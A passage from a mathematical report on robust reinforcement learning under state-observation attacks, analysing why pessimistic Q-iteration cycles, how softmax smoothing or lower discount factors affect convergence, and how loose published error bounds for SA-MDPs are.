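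The proof wrongly exchanges the maximum over policies with the minimum over displays, which lets the agent choose a separate policy for each true state. In this variant, pessimistic Q-iteration compares a worst case of 0.1 for $a_1$ with 0 for $a_2$, chooses $a_1$ at every sweep after the first, and converges to the Q-function of the optimal robust policy.

The second half of the theorem does hold. If the attacker can only show states with the same best action as the true state, the ordinary $Q^*$ is a fixed point, and its greedy policy is optimal under attack because the attack never changes what the policy does. The 2024 paper assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the best action in any state. This is very restrictive on a connected state space, where a chain of small perturbations links any two states, so the same action would have to be best everywhere. The 2025 paper instead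 bars the attacker from showing states whose best action differs from the true state's.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* shows that learning with approximate values can consistently end at an arbitrarily suboptimal policy, even without an attacker and even when the method can represent the optimal policy.

### The same oscillation in greedy learning

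Researchers knew that greedy methods could oscillate long before the SA-MDP. In a 1996 report on "chattering", Geoffrey Gordon described the problem for SARSA, which learns the Q-function of the policy it is following. This policy is usually greedy, with occasional random actions. SARSA converges under standard conditions if every state has its own table entries, but it can oscillate if states share parameters. The simplest kind of sharing is state aggregation, which merges several states into one.

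Merging the two states of the switching example has the same effect as an attacker who always shows $s_1$. Suppose the agent prefers $a_1$ and picks a random action 10% of the time. It then arrives in $s_1$ on 95% of steps, so $a_1$ earns 0.05 on average and $a_2$ earns 0.95. Both actions lead back to the same merged state, so only these rewards distinguish them. SARSA therefore comes to prefer $a_2$, which reverses the averages.

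*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the parameter space into regions that share a greedy policy, and explains such oscillations as the parameters repeatedly crossing the boundaries between regions. For pessimistic Q-iteration in the switching example, the boundary is the line $x=y$. If the agent kept playing $a_1$, the sweeps would converge to $(0,\gamma)$, which lies in the region where it plays $a_2$. If it kept playing $a_2$, they would converge to $(\gamma,0)$, in the region where it plays $a_1$. The sweeps under each policy therefore move the table towards the other policy's region. The CAR operator converges because the limit for its greedy policy, $(0,0)$, lies inside that policy's own region.

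An algorithm can oscillate without diverging. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved that SARSA's parameters approach a bounded region if the policy changes only between episodes. Under each policy, the parameters move towards that policy's fixed point, and a finite problem has only finitely many greedy policies, so all these points lie within a bounded region. Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to show that the learned values are useful. Pessimistic Q-iteration can't diverge either, because if rewards are between 0 and 1 and all entries start at zero, no entry exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$.

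Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, ran a simplified deep Q-learning algorithm three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The algorithm could represent $Q^*$ exactly, and all three runs started from the same parameters, which gave a nearly optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies. In their analysis, giving each state and action its own table entry prevents these failures. Pessimistic Q-iteration still cycles with a full table because the restriction is on its policy, which must use one rule for several true states.

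They attribute the oscillation to a "sliding mode", in which the updates on both sides of a boundary push the parameters back towards it. The switching example behaves this way if each sweep moves the table only a fraction of the distance to its new values. If this fraction shrinks towards zero slowly enough, $x$ and $y$ both converge to $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 4.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. The table then holds the Q-values of the coin toss, but the policy it selects still jumps between "always $a_1$" and "always $a_2$", each of which is worth 0 from one of the states. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* reserves "chattering" for this case, where the parameters converge but the policy keeps changing.

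Smoothing the policy can remove the cycle. As Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, explain, approximate policy iteration may have no fixed point if the policy jumps, but has at least one if the policy changes continuously with the values. A common continuous choice is the softmax policy, which makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is its estimated value and $\tau$ is a temperature. Applying it to the two worst cases in the switching example gives

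$$y_{n+1}-x_{n+1}=-\gamma\tanh\!\Big(\frac{y_n-x_n}{2\tau}\Big).$$

If $\tau\ge\gamma/2$, the difference shrinks to zero and the agent eventually chooses between the two actions with equal probability. At lower temperatures a two-step cycle returns, and its gap approaches $\gamma$ as $\tau$ approaches zero.

The coin toss happens to be a good policy in the switching example, but the same smoothing can produce a poor policy elsewhere. In the variant where "always $a_1$" is optimal, the two worst cases differ by only 0.1, so at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.45$ the smoothed agent plays $a_1$ only 55.5% of the time. Its value from $s_2$ is 5.55 instead of 10.

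## Does a smaller discount factor restore convergence?

A smaller discount factor does not restore convergence in general. Sun and Zheng's proof that pessimistic Q-iteration is not a contraction works only for $\gamma$ above 10/11 (about 0.91), but this threshold comes from the entries of one particular pair of tables and is not a safety limit. Other tables rule out contraction at every positive $\gamma$, and the switching example cycles at every positive $\gamma$.

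### Where 10/11 comes from

Sun and Zheng use three states and three actions. Every action leads to $s_2$, and the attacker may show any state as any other. They compare two tables:

| | $Q_1$: $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Worst case | $Q_2$: $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| $a_2$ | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
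| $a_3$ | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Any display could come from any state, so the agent picks the action with the highest worst-case value over all three states. This is $a_1$ under $Q_1$ and $a_2$ under $Q_2$. The next state is always $s_2$, where $a_1$ is worth 11 under $Q_1$ and $a_2$ is worth 0 under $Q_2$. Both updates add the same rewards, so the updated tables differ by $11\gamma$ in every entry. The largest difference between the original tables is 10, in the entry for $a_2$ in $s_2$. The sweep therefore increases the largest difference when $11\gamma>10$.

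If the agent had played $a_1$ under both tables, the updates would have differed by $9\gamma$, and if it had played $a_2$ under both, by $10\gamma$. The change of action adds only a little to a distance that was already large, and its full effect is visible only when the tables are close together.

Two states and two actions are enough. Again $s_2$ always follows, and either state can be shown as the other. Let $d$ be a small positive number:

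| | $Q_1$: $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $Q_2$: $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 10 | $d$ | 10 |
| $a_2$ | $d$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The worst cases all occur in $s_1$, where the actions are almost equally good. The agent picks $a_2$ under $Q_1$ and $a_1$ under $Q_2$. In $s_2$ these actions are worth 1 and 10, so tables that differ by $d$ before the update differ by $9\gamma$ after it. At $\gamma=0.01$ and $d=0.001$, one sweep multiplies the distance between them by 90.

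As $d$ approaches zero, the updates stay $9\gamma$ apart. The operator is therefore discontinuous at every positive $\gamma$.

Even so, the sweeps converge in both of these problems. Because the next state is always $s_2$, one sweep turns any table into the rewards plus a single constant. The constant shifts all worst cases equally, so the agent picks the same action at every later sweep (if it always breaks ties the same way). With the policy fixed, the remaining sweeps contract by a factor of $\gamma$, whatever the discount factor.

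### When immediate rewards settle the choice

A small discount factor does guarantee convergence if the immediate rewards favour one action clearly enough. The following condition is an original derivation.

For each display $z$, compare the actions by their worst immediate reward over the states that $z$ could hide. Suppose that on every display the best action beats the others by at least $\Delta$, and let $D$ be the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the problem. In sweeps that start from zeros, the estimated values of any two next states differ by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$. Future rewards can therefore change the comparison between two actions by at most $\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$. If this is less than $\Delta$, or equivalently if

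$$\gamma<\frac{\Delta}{D+\Delta},$$

the agent picks the same action for each display at every sweep after the first. The iteration then becomes the evaluation of a fixed policy and converges.

The threshold never exceeds 1/2, because $\Delta$ cannot exceed $D$. In the switching example, both actions have a worst immediate reward of 0, so $\Delta=0$ and no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the condition. But the condition isn't necessary for convergence. In the variant where "always $a_1$" is the optimal robust policy, $\Delta=0.1$ and $D=1$, so the threshold is 1/11, and pessimistic Q-iteration converges even at $\gamma=0.9$.

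Lowering $\gamma$ also makes any remaining oscillation smaller. If the rewards lie between 0 and $D$ and the initial table is all zeros, no two tables from the first sweep onward can differ by more than $\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$. The policy can still change completely from one sweep to the next. Changing $\gamma$ also changes the problem being solved. At $\gamma=0.5$, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

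### A softmax policy that restores contraction

A softmax policy removes the jumps that prevent contraction. How smooth it has to be depends on $\gamma$, and a bound follows from a few inequalities. This bound, too, is an original derivation, not a published theorem.

Let $m_Q(z,a)$ be the lowest value of $Q(s,a)$ over the states $s$ that display $z$ could hide. The agent picks $a$ with a probability $\pi_Q(a\mid z)$ proportional to $e^{\beta m_Q(z,a)}$, where the inverse temperature $\beta$ is $1/\tau$ in the earlier notation. At $\beta=0$ the agent plays at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the pessimistic choice. The rest of the sweep is as before: the attacker shows the display that leaves the agent worst off, and the update becomes

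$$(T_\beta Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{z\in B(s')}\sum_b\pi_Q(b\mid z)\,Q(s',b).$$

Suppose the largest entrywise difference between two tables is $d$. All their entries should lie between the smallest and largest possible discounted totals. This range has width $D/(1-\gamma)$, and the update keeps entries within it.

1. A minimum over the same states changes by at most $d$ when the entries do, so every worst case $m_Q(z,a)$ changes by at most $d$.
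2. Let $h_a$ be the change in the worst case of action $a$, and move from the old worst cases to the new ones in a straight line. The probability of $a$ then changes at the rate $\beta\pi(a)(h_a-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ under the current probabilities. The average distance of $h_a$ from $\bar h$ is at most $d$, because all the changes lie between $-d$ and $d$. The total variation distance between the two policies is half the sum of the absolute changes, so it is at most $\beta d/2$.
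3. For a given true state and display, the expected value changes for two reasons. The new table's entries contribute at most $d$. The new action probabilities contribute at most their total variation distance times the spread of the values, or $\frac{\beta d}{2}\cdot\frac{D}{1-\gamma}$.
4. The attacker's minimum over displays and the average over next states cannot increase this sum. The discount factor multiplies it by $\gamma$.

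Together these steps give

$$\|T_\beta Q_1-T_\beta Q_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\Big(1+\frac{\beta D}{2(1-\gamma)}\Big)\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty.$$

The factor is below 1 if

$$\beta<\frac{2(1-\gamma)^2}{\gamma D}.$$

The same bound holds for a softmax version of the CAR operator, where the agent's scores are the entries for the displayed state and also change by at most $d$.

The table below gives the limits for two actions and $D=1$. The third column gives the highest probability that any permitted softmax policy can approach for its preferred action, even if the two worst cases are as far apart as possible. The last column gives the exact limit for convergence in the switching example, $2/\gamma$.

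| $\gamma$ | Sufficient limit on $\beta$ | Highest action probability | Exact limit in the switching example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | above 0.9999 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.27 | 0.991 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.881 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.555 | 2.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.505 | 2.02 |

A smaller discount factor helps once the policy is smooth. The condition allows an almost deterministic policy at $\gamma=0.1$ but requires a nearly random one at $\gamma=0.9$. It is only a sufficient condition, and in the switching example it is stricter than necessary by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$.

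### Contraction through extra pessimism

A different change restores contraction at every discount factor below 1 without smoothing. Pessimistic Q-iteration chooses actions by their worst case but updates the table with their value in the true state. If the update uses the worst case as well, the value of the next state $s'$ becomes

$$\min_{z\in B(s')}\ \max_x\ \min_{\bar s\in B^{-1}(z)}\ \sum_b x(b)\,Q(\bar s,b),$$

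where $x$ ranges over the probability distributions on actions. None of these minima and maxima can increase the distance between two tables. The whole update therefore contracts by $\gamma$, for the same reason as the max-min update in robust MDPs.

The fixed point never overestimates the resulting policy's true worst-case value in any state. Whatever the agent observes, its chosen action distribution is worth at least as much in the true state as in the worst state consistent with that observation. If exact evaluation of the policy starts from the fixed point, the first sweep therefore cannot lower any value, and neither can later sweeps, which converge to the policy's true worst-case value.

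In the switching example, this update finds the coin toss and its exact value, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. In the variant where "always $a_1$" is optimal, it estimates a value of 1.82 from both states at $\gamma=0.9$ and picks $a_1$ with probability only 0.18, although the optimal policy earns more than 9 from either state. The update treats $s_1$ as possible at every step, even though every action leads to $s_2$. In effect, it lets the attacker replace the true state after each display with any other state in which the same display was possible.

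### A fixed point that the iteration never reaches

Any amount of policy smoothing guarantees that the update has a fixed point, but convergence to that point may require much more smoothing.

The first effect follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The softmax update is continuous at every $\beta$ and keeps the entries within a bounded range, so it always has a fixed point.

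In the switching example, the fixed point is the coin toss. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=10$, and the iteration starts close to the fixed point, with a difference of 0.001 between the two actions' worst cases. Over the next six sweeps, the difference becomes −0.0045, 0.020, −0.091, 0.383, −0.862 and 0.900, and it then keeps alternating between about 0.9 and −0.9. Gradually reducing the smoothing from a higher level doesn't prevent this, because any small deviation from the coin toss grows once the temperature is below the critical value.

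The early published results concern only the existence of fixed points. *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies* (De Farias and Van Roy, 2000) studies value iteration that approximates the table by a weighted sum of given functions. It shows that the resulting operator may have no fixed point, but that a class of randomized policies guarantees at least one. *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) covers partially observed problems in which the agent stores a value for each observation and action. It proves that Q-learning and SARSA have fixed points there under any continuous rule for choosing actions. This setting is close to an observation attack, except that the observation probabilities are fixed.

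Perkins and Precup proved convergence in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, also published in 2002. Their algorithm runs SARSA until it has evaluated the current policy, computes a new policy from the learned values, and repeats. They require the policy to give every action some minimum probability and to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant $c$ times the change in the values. If $c$ is small enough, each round is a contraction on policies, and the algorithm converges to the same policy from any initial policy.

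The theorem doesn't specify how small $c$ must be, because that depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent doesn't know. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a large $c$ and reducing it whenever a round fails to contract. They give no guarantee on the quality of the final policy. They also point out that a small $c$ prevents the agent from strongly favouring an action even when it has correctly learned that the action is much better.

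For softmax policies, $c$ is inversely proportional to the temperature. As Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche note, the greedy policy is the limit of softmax policies whose constants grow without bound, so it should behave like a very steep continuous policy. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang, 2019) added a convergence rate for SARSA that updates its policy after every step. If $c$ is small enough, the mean squared error after $T$ steps is at most of order $\log^3 T/T$.

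Softmax value iteration can have two fixed points even without an attack, as in an example from *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with $\beta=16.55$. Progress is extremely slow between them, and some updates move the estimates further from both. The contraction condition for $T_\beta$ also applies without an attack, which is the special case where the attacker must show the true state. The condition rules out a second fixed point when $\beta$ is low enough.

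Other results need weaker conditions, but they either guarantee less or keep part of the problem fixed. According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), recent work has shown that Q-learning with linear approximation stays bounded if the agent explores with a softmax policy whose temperature adapts to the learned parameters, though bounded parameters can still oscillate. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove convergence under partial observation to the solution of a smoothed MDP, which depends on how often the exploration policy visits each situation. An attacker who adapts to the learned policy can change which true states lie behind each observation, so the smoothed MDP may keep changing.

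### Real discount thresholds for uncertain transitions

When the adversary attacks transitions, the exact robust operator contracts at every $\gamma$ below 1, but some approximate versions contract only when $\gamma$ is below a smaller threshold.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate a fixed policy in problems too large for a full table of values. They store the values as a weighted sum of features, and after each robust update they project the result back onto the tables such sums can represent. The projection can increase the largest entrywise difference between two tables, so the usual proof no longer works. The projection does not increase a Euclidean distance weighted by how often each state occurs in the data, but the robust update may increase this distance.

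Their solution is to limit how far the adversary's transition probabilities $P$ may exceed the probabilities $\hat P$ that generated the data. For some $\beta<1$ (no relation to the softmax parameter), they require

$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\le\beta\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

for every permitted $P$ and all states $s$ and $s'$. In any state, the update then changes by at most $\beta$ times the average difference under $\hat P$, and averaging under $\hat P$ cannot increase the weighted distance. The projected update therefore contracts by $\beta$.

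The example with failing switches shows how strict this condition is. The adversary can choose any failure probability up to 0.1. If switches failed with probability 0.05 in the data, the adversary can double that probability, so the condition requires $\gamma<0.5$. If they failed with probability 0.1, the largest ratio comes from raising the success probability from 0.9 to 1, and the condition allows any $\gamma$ below 0.9. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all permitted transition probabilities must approach those in the data.

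Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive, but show that violating it in a single state can make the iteration diverge. The condition doesn't apply to transitions into a terminal state. It also isn't needed if the approximation computes each value as a weighted average of other values, because such averages cannot increase the largest difference. Merging states into groups is one such approximation.

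*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) has a threshold for another reason. Its update avoids searching for the worst transitions by subtracting a penalty from the ordinary update. For transition uncertainty of radius $\alpha$, the penalty in state $s$ is

$$\alpha\gamma\,\|\pi_s\|\,\|V\|,$$

where $\|\pi_s\|$ and $\|V\|$ are the Euclidean lengths of the action probabilities in $s$ and of the value table. If every entry of a table with $S$ states changes by at most $d$, its length changes by at most $\sqrt S\,d$. The ordinary part of the update changes by at most $\gamma d$, so the total contraction factor is at most

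$$\gamma\big(1+\alpha\sqrt S\big).$$

The factor is below 1 only if $\gamma<1/(1+\alpha\sqrt S)$. With $\alpha=0.01$, this limit is 0.91 for 100 states, 0.5 for 10,000 and 0.09 for a million.

In *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify a flaw in the model, which doesn't require the perturbed transition probabilities to add up to 1. An adversary can add $\alpha/\sqrt S$ to each of the $S$ probabilities, which raises their sum to $1+\alpha\sqrt S$. The extra probability acts like a larger discount factor.

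This can make the iteration diverge. Suppose there is one action and every step in every state gives a reward of −1. At $\gamma=0.9$ the true value is −10, and no valid change in the transitions can affect it. With 10,000 states and $\alpha=0.01$, each sweep of the penalized update multiplies a negative value estimate by 1.8 and subtracts 1, so the estimate falls without limit.

Kumar and colleagues require the probabilities to add up to 1. With the same Euclidean measure of uncertainty, the penalty then depends on how far the values lie from their average instead of on their size. The penalty is zero when all states have the same value, so the update gives the correct −10 in the example. Their operator contracts by exactly $\gamma$, regardless of the number of states.

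Better algorithms can remove the threshold with function approximation too. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, divide learning into blocks. Within each block, they freeze the table that supplies the next-state values and fit the features to the resulting update. If each fit is within $e$ of the exact robust update, the error after a block is at most $\gamma$ times the previous error plus $e$, so over many blocks it settles at no more than $e/(1-\gamma)$. Only the exact operator has to contract, so their guarantee covers every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The approximation error remains. If the features can represent the solution to accuracy $\varepsilon$, reaching that accuracy takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ steps of data, up to logarithmic factors.

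Freezing the table does not help pessimistic Q-iteration in the switching example. Each sweep already computes the next table exactly from a frozen one, and the exact operator itself produces the cycle.

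## How close to optimal are the iterates when contraction fails?

Even without contraction, the tables stay close to the unattacked optimum $Q^*$ if nearby states have similar rewards and transitions and the attacker can only show nearby states. However, policies chosen from these tables can have much lower returns than the tables' values. Sun and Zheng bound the distance to $Q^*$ for pessimistic Q-iteration, and Li and colleagues do so for the CAR operator. Because $Q^*$ assumes no attack, both bounds include losses that no defence could avoid.

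### Sun and Zheng's theorem

In the theorem, states are points in space, and the attacker can show the agent any state within distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Rewards and transitions are assumed to be Lipschitz, meaning that if two states are a distance $d$ apart, their rewards for the same action differ by at most $l_r d$, and the probabilities of reaching any given next state differ by at most $l_p d$. Rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, and the proof also needs them to be nonnegative.

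Let $Q^{\pi_n\circ\nu_n}$ be the Q-function of the policy $\pi_n$ under the attack $\nu_n$, both of which the algorithm derives from table $Q_n$. Theorem 1 states that

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_n\circ\nu_n}\|_\infty\le\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\epsilon\gamma\Big(l_r+\frac{l_p|S|R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The limit superior is the level that the errors eventually stay below, up to an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem therefore covers iterates that cycle forever.

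The proof treats each pessimistic sweep as an ordinary Bellman sweep with a bounded error. Suppose that each $Q_n(\cdot,a)$ changes by at most $Ld$ when its argument moves a distance $d$.

1. In true state $s$, the attacker shows $z$ and the agent plays $b=\pi_n(z)$. The agent chose $b$ for its worst case over all states within $\epsilon$ of $z$. Any two of these states are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and $s$ is one of them, so $Q_n(s,b)\ge\max_a Q_n(s,a)-2\epsilon L$.
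2. A pessimistic sweep therefore falls short of the ordinary sweep $TQ_n$ by at most $2\epsilon\gamma L$ in any entry. The theorem's $\Delta$ is an upper bound on this shortfall.
3. Let $e_n$ be the distance from $Q_n$ to $Q^*$. The ordinary sweep multiplies it by at most $\gamma$ and the shortfall adds at most $\Delta$, so $e_{n+1}\le\gamma e_n+\Delta$. In the limit, $e_n$ is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.
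4. Let $x$ be the distance from $Q^*$ to $Q^{\pi_n\circ\nu_n}$. Going from $Q^*$ to $TQ_n$, then to $Q_{n+1}$, then to $Q^{\pi_n\circ\nu_n}$ gives $x\le\gamma e_n+\Delta+\gamma(e_n+x)$. Solving for $x$ and inserting the limit of $e_n$ gives the theorem.

The published proof has a gap in its first step. The Lipschitz lemma covers the Q-function of a fixed policy under attack, but the proof applies it to the iterate $Q_n$, which may not be the Q-function of any memoryless policy. For instance, the cycling tables in the switching example hold the values of an agent that alternates its actions over time, and no memoryless policy can reproduce those values.

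A direct argument closes the gap. Every table after the first sweep has the form

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_n(s'),$$

where $W_n$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ whatever policy and attack produced it. Moving a distance $d$ changes the reward by at most $l_r d$ and the sum by at most $l_p|S|d\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The iterates are therefore Lipschitz with

$$L=l_r+\frac{\gamma\,l_p|S|R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

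which is slightly smaller than the constant in the paper. Li and colleagues use the same direct argument for the CAR operator.

The attack $\nu_n$ is the most harmful reply according to the current table, but it may not be the worst attack on $\pi_n$ in the long run. The bound still covers the policy's true worst-case value, because the first step of the proof holds for every display the attacker may show, and the rest of the proof still works if any other permitted attack replaces $\nu_n$.

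### What the bound is worth in numbers

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack radius is 0.01, $l_r=1$ and $l_p|S|=1$. If the state space is one unit wide, the attacker can shift the observed state by up to 1% of that width.

| $\gamma$ | $\Delta$ | Bound on the table's error | Bound on the policy's loss | Highest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 2 |
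| 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.48 | 4.32 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 1.98 | 37.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 200 | 39,800 | 100 |

At $\gamma=0.5$ the policy loses at most 9% of the highest possible value. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is almost four times the highest possible value, so it is uninformative. It would become informative only if the radius fell below about 0.0027. The bound grows roughly like $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ because $\Delta$ contains a third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

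If the sweeps start from zero, no entry of $Q_n$ exceeds the corresponding entry of $Q^*$, because a pessimistic sweep never gives larger values than an ordinary one. $Q_n$ therefore cannot overestimate the chosen action's value, which removes one of the two $\gamma e_n$ terms in the last step of the proof and improves the bound to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 19.8, still too large to be useful.

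An agent with no defence at all has a better guarantee. Take the ordinary greedy policy for $Q^*$, and suppose it sees $z$ when the true state is $s$. Its action $b$ is the best one at $z$, and $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $s$, so for every action $a$

$$Q^*(s,b)\ge Q^*(z,b)-\epsilon L\ge Q^*(z,a)-\epsilon L\ge Q^*(s,a)-2\epsilon L.$$

The loss per step is the same as for the pessimistic agent, and there is no table error to add. The total loss in Q-values is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.98 at $\gamma=0.9$. Sun and Zheng don't make this comparison, but it follows from their inequality with $Q_n=Q^*$. Their theorem bounds the loss from pessimism but gives no reason to expect a pessimistic agent to do better under attack than an ordinary one. The case for pessimism has to come from problems where a small change in the display can hide a large change in value, and in those problems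 $L$ is so large that the bound is uninformative.

### Good tables, bad policies

In the switching example, the tables are fairly accurate, but the policies fail. The table below is one of the two limiting tables at $\gamma=0.5$, from which the agent selects "always $a_1$".

| Entry | $Q^*$ | Cycling table | True Q-function of "always $a_1$" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(s_1,a_1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
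| $(s_2,a_1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $(s_1,a_2)$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $(s_2,a_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every entry of the cycling table is within 0.5 of $Q^*$. Yet one limiting table selects "always $a_1$", which is worth 0 from $s_1$, where the unattacked optimum is 2. The other selects "always $a_2$", which is worth 0 from $s_2$.

In the limit, each pessimistic sweep in this example falls short of an ordinary one by 0.25. Using this actual error per sweep, the general argument bounds the table error by $0.25/(1-\gamma)=0.5$ and, for a start from zero, the policy loss in Q-values by $0.25/(1-\gamma)^2=1$. The example attains both bounds. The published formula is much looser. If the two states are one unit apart and the attack radius is 1, then $l_r=1$ and $l_p=0$, so $\Delta=1$ and the formula gives a bound of 6, although no value exceeds 2.

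Approximate value iteration has the same weakness without an attacker. If every sweep has an error of at most $\eta$, the greedy policy's eventual loss is at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, a well-known bound. Sun and Zheng's constant is larger by $1/(1-\gamma)$ because their agent's action isn't quite greedy in the true state. Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the squared factor is unavoidable for arbitrary errors.

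His example is a chain of states with a single decision at one end, where the agent can move down the chain without penalty or stay and incur one. Moving is best because the rest of the chain has no penalties. But one small error per sweep travels up the chain, and the errors accumulate until moving looks as bad as incurring the penalty once. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it incurs the penalty at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and errors of 0.1, the loss approaches 9.

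Scherrer's remedy is to keep the last $m$ policies and play them in turn, starting with the most recent. For large $m$, this removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends the improvement to variants of policy iteration and concludes that near-optimal policies are much easier to compute if they can change over time.

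The same idea works under observation attacks. When pessimistic Q-iteration starts from zeros, $Q_n$ is exactly the worst-case return over the first $n$ rewards for an agent that takes the given first action and then plays $\pi_{n-1},\pi_{n-2},\dots,\pi_1$. This holds even if the attacker knows the schedule, because each sweep lets the attacker choose the most harmful display for the time that remains. The agent's loss is then at most the table's error, $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. In the switching example, this schedule produces the alternating agent behind the inflated table values. The agent only has to track the time step to follow the schedule, and at $\gamma=0.9$ a long schedule guarantees a return of almost 9 from either state, compared with 5 for a coin toss.

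### The intrinsic SA-MDP

Li and colleagues take a different route and restrict the attacker. In their intrinsic SA-MDP, the attacker may show only states from

$$B^*(s)=\big\{z\in B(s):\arg\max_a Q^*(z,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\},$$

the permitted displays that have the same best actions as the true state. They call this set the intrinsic state neighbourhood.

By Theorem 6, $Q^*$ is then a fixed point of the CAR operator, and its greedy policy still achieves the optimal unattacked return when under attack. The greedy policy is therefore an optimal robust policy (Corollary 8), so robustness and performance without an attack do not conflict in this model.

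This doesn't mean that the CAR iteration finds $Q^*$. Theorem 9 gives a distance for Lipschitz rewards and transitions:

$$\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\big(\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty+D_0\big)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\big(L_r+\gamma C L_P\big).$$

$D_0$ is twice the largest change in the initial table between a state and a permitted display, $L_r$ and $L_P$ are the Lipschitz constants of the rewards and of the whole next-state distribution, and $C$ bounds the size of all entries. The last term does not shrink with more sweeps. With the same numbers as before ($L_r=L_P=1$ and a start from zeros), it is 1.8 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.04 at $\gamma=0.5$, slightly below Sun and Zheng's limits for the table. The theorem only keeps the iterates within a region around $Q^*$, where they might still move about, although Li and colleagues describe the result as convergence to a suboptimal solution close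 to $Q^*$. The theorem also bounds only the table, and converting this into a bound on the policy's loss again introduces the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 34.2 at $\gamma=0.9$.

Theorem 9's distance bound holds for every attack of radius $\epsilon$, even without the restriction that the observed and true states have the same best action under $Q^*$. Suppose the current table is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and the agent sees $z$ in true state $s$ and plays $b$, the table's best action at $z$. Applying the chain of inequalities for the undefended agent to this table shows that the value of $b$ at $s$ is within $2\epsilon L$ of the best action's value there. This argument doesn't need the restriction, which matters only for the exact statements in Theorem 6 and Corollary 8.

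### A wrong fixed point inside the intrinsic SA-MDP

When states are far apart, the CAR iteration can go completely wrong even if the attacker obeys the restriction. Consider two states, each of which the attacker may show as the other, with $\gamma=0.9$:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$ | reward 1, stay in $s_1$ | reward 0, stay in $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | reward 0, go to $s_1$ | reward 0.5, stay in $s_2$ |

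Without an attack, $a_1$ is the best action in both states. Its value is 10 in $s_1$, compared with 9 for the alternative, and 9 in $s_2$, compared with 8.6. The problem is therefore an intrinsic SA-MDP, and the policy "always $a_1$" has value 10 in $s_1$ and 9 in $s_2$ under any attack.

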